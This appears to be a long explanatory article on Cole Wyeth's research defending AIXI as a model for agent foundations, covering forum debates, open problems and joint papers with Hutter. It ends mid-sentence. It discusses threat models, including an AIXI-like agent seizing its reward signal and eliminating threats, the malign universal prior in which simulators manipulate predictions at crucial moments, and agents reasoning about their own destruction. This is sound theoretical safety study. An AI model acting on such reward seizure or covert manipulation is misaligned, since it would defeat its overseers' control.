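# Cole Wyeth: research on AIXI and AI alignment

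## Who Cole Wyeth is and what AIXI is

Cole Wyeth is a computer scientist who works on the theory of ideally intelligent agents and its use in AI safety. They are a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, where Ming Li supervises them, and Marcus Hutter is their outside adviser. Li and Paul Vitányi wrote the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the length of the shortest description of a piece of data. Hutter, a researcher at Google DeepMind and professor at the Australian National University, proposed AIXI in 2000. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. Most of Wyeth's papers since 2023 are about AIXI or the theory behind it.

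Wyeth appears not to have finished their doctorate. Their profile on LessWrong, a forum where a good deal of AI safety research first appears, still lists their occupation as PhD student, and its newest post dates from 14 August 2026. The profile also says they sometimes build robots, "professionally or otherwise". Wyeth's earliest published work is on robotic obstacle avoidance, which they worked on as an undergraduate research assistant at the University of Minnesota. Standard methods estimate an obstacle's position without identifying it. In *Semantically-Aware Strategies for Stereo-Visual Robotic Obstacle Avoidance*, Hong, de Langis and colleagues (2021) added a vision system that recognises objects, so that a robot could consider what kind of obstacle it faced when choosing its route.

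Wyeth next worked in applied mathematics, on a problem called group synchronization. One example is working out which way a camera was facing in each of many photographs of a building, using estimates of how far it turned between pairs of photographs, when some of those estimates are badly wrong. The true turns around any closed loop of photographs must cancel out, which gives a way to check the estimates. *Robust Group Synchronization via Quadratic Programming* (2022), written with Yunpeng Shi and Gilad Lerman, builds this check into an optimisation problem that estimates how corrupt each measurement is. In a 2023 master's thesis of the same title, written in mathematics at Minnesota with Lerman as adviser, Wyeth reported that the method tolerates as much corruption as information theory allows and, under mild conditions, recovers the corruption levels exactly.

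Wyeth's first paper on algorithmic information theory appeared in June 2023, the same month as the thesis. *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2023) uses circuits of logic gates in a field that normally measures simplicity by programs. Unlike a program, which may run forever, a circuit always returns an answer. An online bibliography, *Cole Wyeth*, lists eight papers from 2021 to 2025, and every one after the synchronization paper is about programs, compression or AIXI.

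By April 2025, Wyeth and Hutter had written *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which examines the standard complaints against AIXI. In a LessWrong post of the same title, Wyeth credited the Long-Term Future Fund with supporting the work. The fund, which made grants for AI safety and other projects bearing on humanity's long-term prospects, has since closed. EA Funds named a Transformative AI Fund as its replacement in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

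Wyeth and Hutter soon began working together on more than papers. Hutter had more applicants than he could supervise and wanted a community to connect students with other senior researchers. Wyeth helped set it up and built most of its website. They opened the website to AI safety researchers in August 2025 with *Launching new AIXI research community website reading group*. Since July 2026 they have also worked together at AIXI Labs, a London non-profit for safety research, where Wyeth is founder and executive director and Hutter is research director.

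Wyeth holds papers and forum posts to different standards. A paper's central claims should be ones Wyeth can still stand by in ten years, usually theorems with proofs and some cautious speculation. Wyeth writes posts to learn, tries to have changed their mind by the end of one, and often changes it again after reading the comments. So a forum remark shouldn't get as much weight as a theorem from the same month as a statement of what Wyeth thinks.

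### Program length and prediction

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded it independently in the 1960s. Unlike Claude Shannon's older information theory, which deals with random sources and the strings they might emit, it assigns a complexity to each individual string without reference to a source.

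*Distributed compression through the lens of algorithmic information theory* (2017) illustrates this with two strings of 32 bits. One consists of 32 zeros, and "2⁵ zeros" describes it completely. The other came from atmospheric noise, and the only obvious way to convey it is to write it out. The first string has low complexity and the second high, although a fair coin would produce either with the same probability.

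The length of a description depends on the language, so the theory measures lengths on a fixed universal computer *U*, meaning one that can run any program. Anyone who prefers another universal computer can put a translator in front of their programs. The translator has a fixed length, so the two measures never differ by more than a constant. That constant hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can matter more than anything else for a string of 32 bits.

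Solomonoff turned program length into a method of prediction. Suppose that someone feeds *U* a program written by coin flips. A particular program *p* with a length of ℓ(*p*) bits comes up with probability 2 to the power of −ℓ(*p*), so each additional bit halves its chances. The universal distribution, also called the Solomonoff prior, assigns to a string *x* the total probability that the output begins with *x*:

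$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over all programs whose output starts with *x* (adding idle bits to the end of a program doesn't make it a new one). The predicted probability that the next bit is a 1 is *M*(*x*1) divided by *M*(*x*). This prediction uses only the programs that match the data so far, each with its original weight.

Short programs get more weight partly because of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, and partly because this weighting comes with a guarantee. Suppose the data come from a program of 5 bits. That program contributes 1/32 to *M*(*x*) however long *x* grows, so *M*(*x*) can never fall below 1/32. Each new bit multiplies *M*(*x*) by the probability the predictor gave that bit, so the predictor's total surprise over an infinite sequence, measured in bits, is at most 5. In general, a predictor that starts with no knowledge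 of the data has a total surprise no greater than the length of the true program.

*M* is a semimeasure, which means that its probabilities may add up to less than one. Under an ordinary probability assignment, the chance of *x* followed by 0 and the chance of *x* followed by 1 add up to the chance of *x*. Under *M* they add up to less, because some programs print *x* and then halt or loop forever without printing anything more. Their weight counts towards *x* but towards neither continuation. For example, if half of the weight of the programs that print *x* belongs to those that print 0 next, three tenths to those that print 1, and the remaining fifth to those that print nothing more, the predictions sum to 0.8.

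Scaling 0.5 and 0.3 up to 0.625 and 0.375 makes them sum to 1. There are other ways to distribute the missing 0.2, and AIXI Labs lists how an ideal predictor should do it as one of the field's open problems.

### The AIXI formula

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. An agent also acts, and what it sees next may depend on what it does. In Hutter's model the two sides take turns: the agent sends out an action *a*, and the environment returns a percept *e*, which contains an observation and a numerical reward *r*. AIXI predicts the percepts with the universal distribution and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The theory of AIXI and its variants goes by the name of universal artificial intelligence. At turn *t*, with *m* as the last turn that counts, the choice is:

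$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big[r_t + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

This is easiest to read from right to left. Each *q* is a program for a possible environment, which takes in actions and returns percepts. The last sum includes every *q* that would return this series of percepts given this series of actions, and weights each by its length, as before. The early part of the series is the agent's real history, so environments inconsistent with that history contribute nothing.

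The square bracket holds the total reward from now until turn *m* along one possible future. In front of it, sums over percepts alternate with maxima over actions. The sums average over the percepts because the agent doesn't control them. The maxima reflect the assumption that the agent will choose the best action at each later turn, given what it has seen by then. The "arg max" at the far left returns the best first action, whereas "max" would return that action's value.

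A small case shows the machinery at work. Suppose that only two environments fit the history so far, with programs of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of four to one, which gives relative weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The agent has one choice left to make:

| | First environment (3 bits, weight 0.8) | Second environment (5 bits, weight 0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
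| Action B | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |

The agent picks A, even though B has the bigger prize. Now suppose a lamp turns green before the agent chooses, but the 3-bit program would have made it red. That program no longer reproduces the history, so it drops out of the sum and only the other program counts. A is now worth 0 and B is worth 3, so the agent picks B. This learning requires no separate rule, because the agent only removes the program that doesn't fit and leaves the original weights unchanged.

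The alternation of sums and maxima matters once the agent can plan ahead. Suppose it can spend one unrewarded turn looking at the lamp before it makes its single rewarded choice. It has a 0.8 probability of learning that it is in the first environment, where it will choose A and get 1, and a 0.2 probability of learning that it is in the second, where it will choose B and get 3. Looking first is therefore worth 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, compared with 0.8 for choosing at once. AIXI gathers information when doing so raises its expected reward, without any built-in curiosity.

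The same example shows that the agent's choice can depend on which universal computer is used. The lengths of 3 and 5 bits hold for one computer. On another they could be reversed, which would make B worth 2.4 and A worth 0.2, and the agent would choose differently given the same evidence. A predictor recovers from an awkward choice of computer, because the data keep coming and the constant adds to its error only once. An agent may not, because its early actions determine which data it sees, and some of those actions may be impossible to undo.

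No computer can run AIXI. Evaluating the last sum requires knowing which of infinitely many programs reproduce a given history, and some programs run for a very long time without showing whether they will ever print another symbol. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine this for every program. We can run more programs for longer, adding the weight of each one that matches the history, and the total will rise towards the true value. But we can never tell how far away the true value still is, so when two actions are close in value, we may never find out which is better.

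AIXI is thus an ideal rather than a design. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) described it as a "sound and complete mathematical model for a super intelligent agent". The introduction to *AIXIjs*, a browser demonstration by John Aslanides and colleagues, more modestly describes AIXI and its variants as attempts to define rational behaviour if "computation weren't an issue". Similarly, unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, since one could search every line to its end. Nobody can do that, but the definition of perfect play still establishes what chess programs approximate. The claim that AIXI does the same for intelligence in general is much bigger, and much of Wyeth's work depends on some version of it.

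### Agent foundations and the embedded agent

Agent foundations seeks a mathematical account of agents in order to make advanced AI safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley did much to establish the field. Its premise is that nobody can prove anything reassuring about a very capable system without first defining what it means for such a system to have goals, hold beliefs or accept correction. Most people in the field moved on from AIXI, although it looks like an obvious place to start because it precisely defines a very capable agent.

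The problem was that AIXI is not part of the world it acts on. An embedded agent is, and that world can read, change or destroy it. Any real AI system is embedded, since it runs on chips that can overheat, its owners can inspect its memory, and somebody can switch it off. In Hutter's formula, actions go out and percepts come in, but the calculation that connects them happens outside the environment. An environment program *q* can return any percepts, including a reward of zero on every turn from now on, but it can't alter the "arg max". Philosophers call a view that separates mind from world dualism, so critics describe AIXI as a dualistic agent.

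Incomputability makes the separation worse. Every environment that AIXI considers is a computer program, and AIXI is not computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world containing an exact copy of AIXI. A computable approximation doesn't fully solve this, because a machine of limited size generally can't simulate all of itself along with everything around it.

The usual example is a robot controlled by AIXI that considers dropping an anvil on the box holding its own circuits. AIXI may have seen anvils flatten many other boxes, but it still plans the turns after the impact with the same chain of maxima, as if it would still be there to choose. The formula alone doesn't settle whether a few lighter knocks beforehand would teach it to be careful.

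Many researchers therefore treated AIXI as a theory of the wrong kind of thing and looked elsewhere for a theory of embedded agents. But the case against AIXI had mostly rested on intuition and examples. Wyeth and Hutter write of "commonly asserted failures", and in *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of LessWrong posts, Wyeth calls the limitations "informally-stated". Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and couldn't find one.

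## The defence of AIXI on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Wyeth concluded that the field had given up on AIXI too early, and argued this mostly on LessWrong and its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. *AIXI Agent foundations* argues that universal artificial intelligence should be a central paradigm for agent foundations, and that researchers should prove AIXI's alleged failures within the theory before discarding it. Wyeth expected that small changes would fix many of these failures and that others would never come up in practice.

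Wyeth thinks a proof that AIXI fails would be useful. Even AIXI's critics usually accept it as an excellent model of superintelligence in a restricted setting, so finding exactly where it breaks should help explain why alignment is hard. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, routinely prove results about the obstacles they meet. The forum posts mostly argue informally, but Wyeth and Hutter later proved some results about embeddedness.

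### The list of open problems

Wyeth set out the programme in September 2024 in *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations*. The programme depends on the claim, which Wyeth calls "load bearing", that the most direct way to understand real superintelligent systems is to analyse agents similar to AIXI. A superintelligence that reasons with probabilities needs a rich set of hypotheses and something to maximise, so Wyeth expects it to share at least AIXI's structure.

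Wyeth compares AIXI to the Riemann integral, which calculus courses teach first. The Riemann integral fails on some functions that the later Lebesgue integral can handle, but it was an important step towards it. The comparison supports his defence of AIXI only if the right theory of embedded agents resembles AIXI, which the critics doubt.

Many of the problems are pure mathematics, such as exactly how far AIXI is from computable and how to define an expected value under a semimeasure. Wyeth has since marked several of the semimeasure problems as solved, mostly in Wyeth's own work. Another question is what the universal distribution does in a world with a simple overall structure and very complicated details. Ideally it would find the structure first and treat the details as noise.

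Other problems bear directly on safety. Wyeth expects that AIXI, if it worked in the real world, would seize control of its reward signal (wireheading) and then eliminate anything that might threaten it. Wyeth wants to show that most carelessly chosen goals are just as dangerous, but this first requires a version of AIXI that can pursue goals other than reward.

Another question on the list is what people could safely do with a perfect predictor that has no goals of its own. Hutter gave the discouraging answer that somebody could simply ask it for the source code of the best possible agent. Wyeth turned this into an exercise, to construct a text that the predictor would continue with such code, and suggested that anyone who succeeds consider keeping the details quiet.

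### Replies to the critics

In January 2025 Wyeth went through the objections one by one in a post called "Rebuttals for ~all criticisms of AIXI". They later changed "Rebuttals" to "Responses" and called the old title "a drastic overstatement". Wyeth now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but too informal.

The most general objection is that AIXI is outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this by contrasting Alexei, who plays a video game from the outside, with Emmy, who is part of her world. It calls AIXI a good model of Alexei. Wyeth agrees that AIXI is a dualist, but thinks an "embarrassingly small modification" could fix or at least patch the problem. He supports this conjecture mostly by analogy, arguing that people got by for thousands of years while believing in a separate soul, and that the standard training of language models doesn't address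 embeddedness either.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised another problem in *AIXI and Existential Despair*. A physical approximation of AIXI might learn enough physics to see that the computer it runs on already accounts for its outputs. It would then doubt that its decisions have any effect. Its choices would depend only on far-fetched hypotheses in which they do, so it would behave erratically.

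Wyeth disagrees, because in Hutter's formula every environment program receives the agent's actions as an input that doesn't add to the program's length. As long as the actuators do what AIXI chose, that input explains the actions perfectly, and a program that derived them from the physics of a chip would need extra code. This argument is strongest for AIXI itself, whose choices no program can compute. It is weaker for an approximation, because a program that simulates the whole physical world already contains the chip and may need extra code to override the chip's output with the input. Neither side has shown which program is shorter.

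Wyeth also argues that hypotheses in which actions don't matter should cancel out. Suppose AIXI gives these hypotheses a total weight of 0.9 and expects a reward of 0.5 from them whatever it does. Under the hypotheses with the remaining 0.1 of the weight, action A yields a reward of 1 and action B yields 0. A is then worth 0.55 and B 0.45, so AIXI still chooses A, just as it would without the other hypotheses. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't address Christiano's worry that the remaining 0.1 would consist of bizarre hypotheses.

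### The anvil

In the anvil example, AIXI plans as if it would survive the impact. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that even a detailed and accurate model of its own hardware wouldn't change this.

Hutter had always insisted to Wyeth that AIXI wouldn't drop the anvil. They disagreed for some time before finding out that they were using different definitions of what AIXI does after an action it wouldn't have chosen. Suppose AIXI decides to raise its left arm, but an engineer's electrode makes it raise the right one. Under the first definition, the history records "right" as AIXI's action, and the camera shows the right arm going up, so there is nothing to explain. Wyeth compares this to taking over the controller after watching a clumsy friend play a video game, since the friend's mistakes contain no information about the rules of the game.

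Under the second definition, AIXI ignores the recorded action and recalculates what it would have chosen given everything it has seen. The result is "left", but the camera shows "right", and the best explanation for the mismatch involves the electrode. If engineers repeat such harmless tampering, AIXI should learn how physical events in its hardware disturb its actions. It could then predict that an anvil would disturb them permanently, perhaps with zero reward from then on.

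Wyeth proved part of this. Let μ be the environment, *f* the tampering, and μ with subscript *f* the same environment with the tampering counted as part of it. If *V* is the expected total reward, then

$$V^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu} = V^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}$$

The left side of the equation describes the modified agent, whose actions somebody corrupts. The right side describes ordinary AIXI in a world that itself scrambles the agent's actions. The two do equally well, so the modified agent handles tampering as well as AIXI handles any other difficult feature of its environment. The step from this equation to the anvil problem is informal. It assumes that the agent approximates AIXI very well and that engineers let it learn from mild tampering before giving it powerful actuators.

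Wyeth doesn't claim to have solved embeddedness this way. He suspected, but couldn't prove, that an approximation of AIXI with more computing power might look back on its earlier, worse choices as corrupted and conclude that it should acquire still more computing power. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry on the anvil problem now mentions that redefining AIXI's behaviour may fix the problem in practice.

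Commenters disputed the comparison with humans. They argued that people who believed in souls still felt pain, and that people who can't feel pain do the equivalent of dropping anvils on themselves, such as poking out an eye for fun or walking on an injured foot until it has to be amputated. Wyeth answered that engineers can give AIXI pain too, by lowering its reward when its body is at risk. One commenter accepted this, and added that AIXI could receive pain signals long before it knew what they meant and would learn to avoid pain as its model of the world improved. Wyeth's reply seems fair, but it depends on engineers knowing in advance what to protect.

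### Readable code and decision theory

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed a game that AIXI can't win. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another agent, Omega, carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if it reads the first eight registers of Rob's memory and finds a simple program there that is certain to drop Rob's cargo.

Rob runs AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on running time and program length. AIXItl controls only Rob's output register, so it can't write the required program into the other registers. It never gets the $100, however long it trains, although a short hand-written program wins easily.

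In a more realistic variant, Omega measures Rob's heat. If both agents cooperate, each gets 2. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but working out how takes heavy computation, which generates heat. A wary Omega defects whenever Rob warms up, which leaves both with 1. AIXItl is always hot because it can't stop searching through a vast number of programs, so a wary Omega would always defect against it.

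Wyeth first points out that nobody can read AIXI's code because no code implements AIXI, but admits that Soares largely avoids this mistake by using AIXItl. Wyeth's main reply is that situations where someone reads an agent's code almost never arise in practice, and that humans would do badly in them too. For example, a patient whose doctor required a particular brain scan result before treating them couldn't produce it at will, except perhaps by thinking about certain things. Wyeth suggests giving an approximation of AIXI a similar ability by having an inner agent choose which thoughts an outer one works through.

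This is a design sketch, and nobody has shown that it wins Soares's game. The claim about rarity also looks weaker for software than for people, since whoever runs a program can read its memory. Soares called AIXI a powerful toy model and said he wasn't condemning it. He wanted a model suited to studying agents that rewrite themselves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objects to AIXI's decision theory. AIXI follows causal decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what it causes. Yudkowsky prefers functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone computes it, including inside a predictor. Agents following the two theories choose differently in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would not also take a second box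 containing a thousand dollars. An agent following causal decision theory takes both boxes, because the prediction has already been made, and usually finds the closed box empty. Yudkowsky fears that a superintelligence with this flaw could easily be exploited by another that made clever threats.

Wyeth gives two replies. The first is that a superintelligence that saw the danger could hide its code or build a successor with a better decision theory. The second is that a predictor would usually have to simulate the agent to know what it will do. An agent that can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation has a causal reason to leave the second box, because its choice may determine whether the first box is filled. Wyeth put a question mark after this argument, which requires a simulated copy that cares how much money the original gets.

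If an adversary can exploit the code without running it, Wyeth thinks this is an engineering problem, and that security and cryptography will help more than a cleaner decision theory. Wyeth also suspects that no ideal decision theory of the kind Yudkowsky wants exists, and notes that nobody has precisely formulated functional decision theory.

### Bounded reasoning and self-improvement

Abram Demski, another agent foundations researcher, objects that Solomonoff's method is an unrealistic model of a reasoner with limited time. Such a reasoner can know every step of a calculation and still be unsure of the result because it hasn't done the calculation yet. Solomonoff's predictor has unlimited computing power, so it never has this kind of uncertainty.

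Wyeth thinks Demski is probably right. They still value AIXI as the limit that real systems approach, and they doubt that how a system handles limited computation will matter much for understanding early superintelligence, though this is another conjecture. A commenter pointed out that a theorem about one approximation of AIXI doesn't automatically hold for another, so each would need its own proof. Wyeth called this a good point and said the post should cover it.

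Wyeth concedes more on self-improvement, saying that the original AIXI model "has nothing to say about it". But Wyeth argues that safe self-improvement isn't the main obstacle, because an aligned agent slightly more capable than humans would already put humanity in a much better position and could help with the rest. One commenter objected that this skips over systems at about human level, since a group of artificial engineers could build better successors without any one of them rewriting itself. Wyeth replied that this would go much better if people had already aligned the human-level agents. That is surely true, but it doesn't make it likely that people will have aligned them by then.

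### Bad priors and the malign prior

The objection with the best mathematical support came from two researchers working on the theory itself, Jan Leike and Hutter. They showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a bad enough choice of universal computer can make AIXI follow a useless policy, such as repeating one action forever. This happens when the computer gives a very short description to the hypothesis that any other action leads to permanent misery. AIXI then never tries anything else, so it never finds out that the hypothesis is false.

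Wyeth thinks this result is natural, though some people took it as the end of the AIXI programme. He thinks so because the choice of computer contains some knowledge about the world, and a cautious agent shouldn't test what looks like a catastrophe. AIXI also learns to predict the consequences of the actions it does take, so a teacher could still correct its mistakes by showing it a suitable history. This is a sound reading of the theorem, but it means we can no longer hope that AIXI would do well in every environment without help.

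Christiano had argued in 2016 that the universal distribution might be "malign", meaning that intelligent beings inside its hypotheses could manipulate whoever uses it. Wyeth calls the user's universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The universal distribution weights a program by its length and ignores how long it runs. A short program that simulates an entire universe for billions of years therefore gets a high weight.
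2. Some of those universes develop life and eventually a civilisation with enormous computing power. One of them is Adversaria.
3. Its inhabitants care about what happens in other universes, and they work out that decision makers in Predictoria use the universal distribution to make predictions.
4. They run many simulations of Predictoria that match its history exactly, up to some important decision. Then they interfere.
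5. A predictor in Predictoria can't rule out being in one of these simulations, because they fit all its data. Its forecasts at the crucial moment therefore shift towards whatever the simulators have arranged.

Wyeth was at first exasperated that people kept making claims about the universal distribution without proof, and wrote "please I am begging you to prove theorems". Wyeth thought the simulation story only added length to the description of ordinary physics. They also argued that different simulators might push in different directions, and that every year without interference would make the story less likely. Wyeth agreed here with the blogger nostalgebraist, who explained in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* why the argument had never made sense to them.

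Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, replied by counting bits. Assume that both universes have the same physical laws *P*, and write *K* for the length of the shortest description:

$$\text{real: } K(P) + K(\text{start of Predictoria} \mid P) + K(\text{location of the planet})$$
$$\text{simulated: } K(P) + K(\text{start of Adversaria} \mid P) + K(\text{location of the simulation})$$

The civilisation and its computers add nothing to the second line, because they develop from the starting conditions and need no further description. The two totals may therefore be close. Adversaria can also run a trillion simulations (about 2⁴⁰), so even if each one took 30 bits more to describe than the real planet, together they would outweigh it by about a thousand to one.

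Wyeth still thought that the complexity of the simulation story had to include the information needed to locate the planet, just as the ordinary story's did. They changed their mind at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University, after talking to Demski, Vanessa Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant and especially Sam Eisenstat. By early April 2025 they had explained why in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*.

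The universal distribution is defined without assuming that anyone is using it, so the data could come from anywhere, including the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The ordinary explanation therefore needs bits to specify that they come from a sensor on a robot on an inhabited planet. The Adversaria explanation already includes most of that information, because Adversaria's inhabitants only simulate decision makers. The remaining comparison is between the length of a description of Adversaria's physics and the length of a pointer to one particular predictor, and Wyeth didn't see why the physics had to be much longer.

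The prediction guarantee for Solomonoff's method doesn't rule this out, because it limits the predictor's total surprise over all time but not its timing. A commenter on Wyeth's post similarly argued that a hypothesis with its own goals could predict correctly for as long as it chose, then make its one false prediction when the error would matter.

Wyeth still has many doubts. Adversaria must be simple, and it must develop intelligent life fairly early, because pointing to a very late moment in its history takes extra bits. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake, and they may have to coordinate with rival simulators. Predictoria must be able to reason about what they want.

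Wyeth also argues that important moments with short descriptions become rarer over time, so a predictor should eventually learn that nobody is interfering. But that could take many years, and Wei Dai thinks simulators could avoid it by restarting from copies they hadn't touched.

Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the universal distribution "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'" They now see the argument as an unnecessarily complicated example of the bad-prior problem. This view seems about right for an argument that nobody has turned into a theorem, and it differs greatly from Wyeth's original view that the argument was simply weak.

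The reversal fits Wyeth's rule that a paper should hold up for ten years, while a post is for changing its author's mind. In mid-2025 Wyeth began to rely more on posts. They thought human-level general AI was less likely than not within a few years, but likely enough that sharing safety research quickly mattered more than academic success. Most of their work would now appear online unpolished, long before publication. That July they posted *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), which brings together a year and a half of research.

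### "We are confused about agency"

Wyeth made his largest concession in an argument with Richard Ngo, who thinks of an agent as a coalition of cooperating subagents. Ngo expects AIXI to be a useful model only of agents that can plan in the real world as precisely as the best chess programs plan in chess, a level of ability he considers well beyond superintelligence. Wyeth answered that subagents in a well-designed agent become parts of a machine with a single purpose, and that the best learning systems don't look like coalitions.

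Wyeth later added that they were "increasingly convinced that Bayesianism is not a complete theory of intelligence" and that it might not be the best basis for agent foundations. AIXI's guarantees require the true environment to be among its hypotheses, and they had become less sure that this ever holds for an agent inside our universe. They still weren't persuaded by coalitions.

In February 2026 Wyeth wrote about the field's culture in *We are confused about agency*. The title is a common saying among researchers around MIRI, who often use it to argue that AI development should wait for better mathematics. Wyeth thinks the saying partly signals group membership, and puts the probability that it is false as a description of what people know at about 65%. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory all study agents and share powerful concepts, although learning them all is very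 hard for one person.

Wyeth compares agency to life. Biology has general principles, such as evolution, and many different mechanisms, and nobody expects one equation to cover them all. Wyeth would rather name particular confusions that matter for safety, such as how people could read what a powerful learning system knows, and what it would mean for a system to reliably let others correct it.

Ngo objected that the saying was about the existing paradigm, in which agents maximise expected utility. Ngo argued that the paradigm's anomalies suggest a better one can be found, and that physicists before Einstein could have defended their ideas of space and time just as Wyeth defends current ideas of agency. Wyeth saw no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power, and said that AI safety is an engineering problem, more like landing on the Moon than inventing relativity.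 Another commenter thought that, if so, the field had got about as far as the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher, criticised the comparison with life. He argued that people who lack a basic concept often can't tell that it is missing. Biologists before Darwin also had a large literature, and a biologist in 1900 knew about evolution but not how genes regulate one another. Benson-Tilsen also doubted that anyone could understand trust or correction in a mind without understanding minds in general, because a mind that rewrites itself may discard whatever part researchers had understood.

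Wyeth agreed that the field lacks the concepts it needs for alignment and suggested "We are confused about AI alignment" as a narrower and more useful slogan. But they thought it was a strategic mistake to aim for a theory of minds when one wants a theory of trust.

Benson-Tilsen's point about missing concepts is hard to answer, since a large literature is weak evidence that nothing fundamental is missing. Wyeth's position also fits poorly with their earlier thesis. If there is no elegant theory of bounded agents to find, AIXI can still be the standard account of an ideal agent, but it is less clear why it should be the central paradigm for the agents people build.

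## The papers with Marcus Hutter

On the forums, Wyeth repeatedly asked AIXI's critics for proofs, and his papers with Hutter supply some. Much of the work in these papers concerns the probability lost when a program stops producing output, a detail that looks minor in the basic theory.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world. The most direct repair is to let one universal distribution *M* predict the whole history, actions included, as a single sequence. Researchers generally assumed that this wouldn't work, but Wyeth and Hutter knew of no detailed analysis. They call the repaired agent joint AIXI. It forecasts the next percept *e* from the history *h* and its latest action *a*:

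$$M(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{M(h_{<t}a_te_t)}{M(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

Joint AIXI treats its action as part of the data, so the action changes the weights of the hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, it will rain and the agent takes an umbrella with probability 0.9. Under the second, it stays dry and the agent takes one with probability 0.1. Joint AIXI's probability of rain rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when it considers taking the umbrella, and falls to 0.1 when it considers leaving it at home. An agent that dislikes rain therefore has a reason to leave its umbrella at home. For ordinary AIXI, the probability stays at 0.5 either way because the action is only an input.

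Judging an action by the evidence it provides is called evidential decision theory, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a mistake. Wyeth and Hutter instead proved a failure of learning. Joint AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can generate, so the true history may match none of them and the usual learning guarantee doesn't apply. Since they had nothing useful to assume about the actions, Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

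Their test environment is about as simple as possible: the action is one bit, and the percept repeats it. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that the universal distribution can fail to learn that every second bit of a sequence copies the bit before. For joint AIXI, this means that there is an endless series of actions for which

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t} M(e_i = a_i \mid h_{<i}a_i) \to 0$$

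Each factor is the probability the agent assigned to the percept it then received. The product goes to zero because that probability is repeatedly well below 1. Ordinary AIXI includes the copying rule among its hypotheses, so its corresponding product never falls below that rule's weight, for example 1/32.

Scaling the forecasts up so that they sum to 1 fixes this. Wyeth and Hutter show that the scaled forecasts learn any deterministic environment, even if an adversary picks the actions, so the probability of the correct percept goes to 1. This implies that, in the long run, the shortfall in the unscaled forecasts came from programs that had stopped predicting anything, not from the agent expecting the wrong bit.

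This supports the critics less than they might have hoped, because a deployed joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would ever produce the damaging series. Nobody has shown that scaling works when the environment involves chance, either. Wyeth and Hutter also describe another way of combining the hypotheses, whose forecasts are never worse than either agent's by more than a constant factor. They call it "rather fascinating" but don't develop it. They think the problem already has a neat solution if the agent's hypotheses can include its own behaviour.

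### Agents that can model one another

Two ordinary AIXI agents can't model each other, because none of AIXI's hypotheses contains a copy of AIXI. Two computable players that try to predict each other by running each other's programs also get stuck, because the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever finishes.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game indefinitely, update their beliefs about one another and always play the best response to those beliefs. They showed that such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The result requires a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives some positive probability to what the others actually do.

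So we need a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Adding a missing best response doesn't guarantee this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that the addition changes the other player's beliefs, and so that player's best response, which may now be missing from the class.

Some small classes of strategies work. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class contains the strategies that cooperate until a chosen turn or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect for good. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the class. But players who consider only these strategies can't learn any other pattern of behavior. The class of all strategies is too large to have a useful set of starting weights.

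*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), by Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, constructs a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the class's own best responses. Leike and Taylor had published an earlier version with Benya Fallenstein in 2016. That version concentrated on games whose rules the players don't know and, according to the new paper, didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

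The construction uses a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. This one takes a program *T*, an input *x* and a threshold *p*, and answers whether *T* outputs 1 on *x* with probability greater than *p*. *T* may use random bits and may consult the same oracle. For each *T* and *x* there must be a number *q* such that

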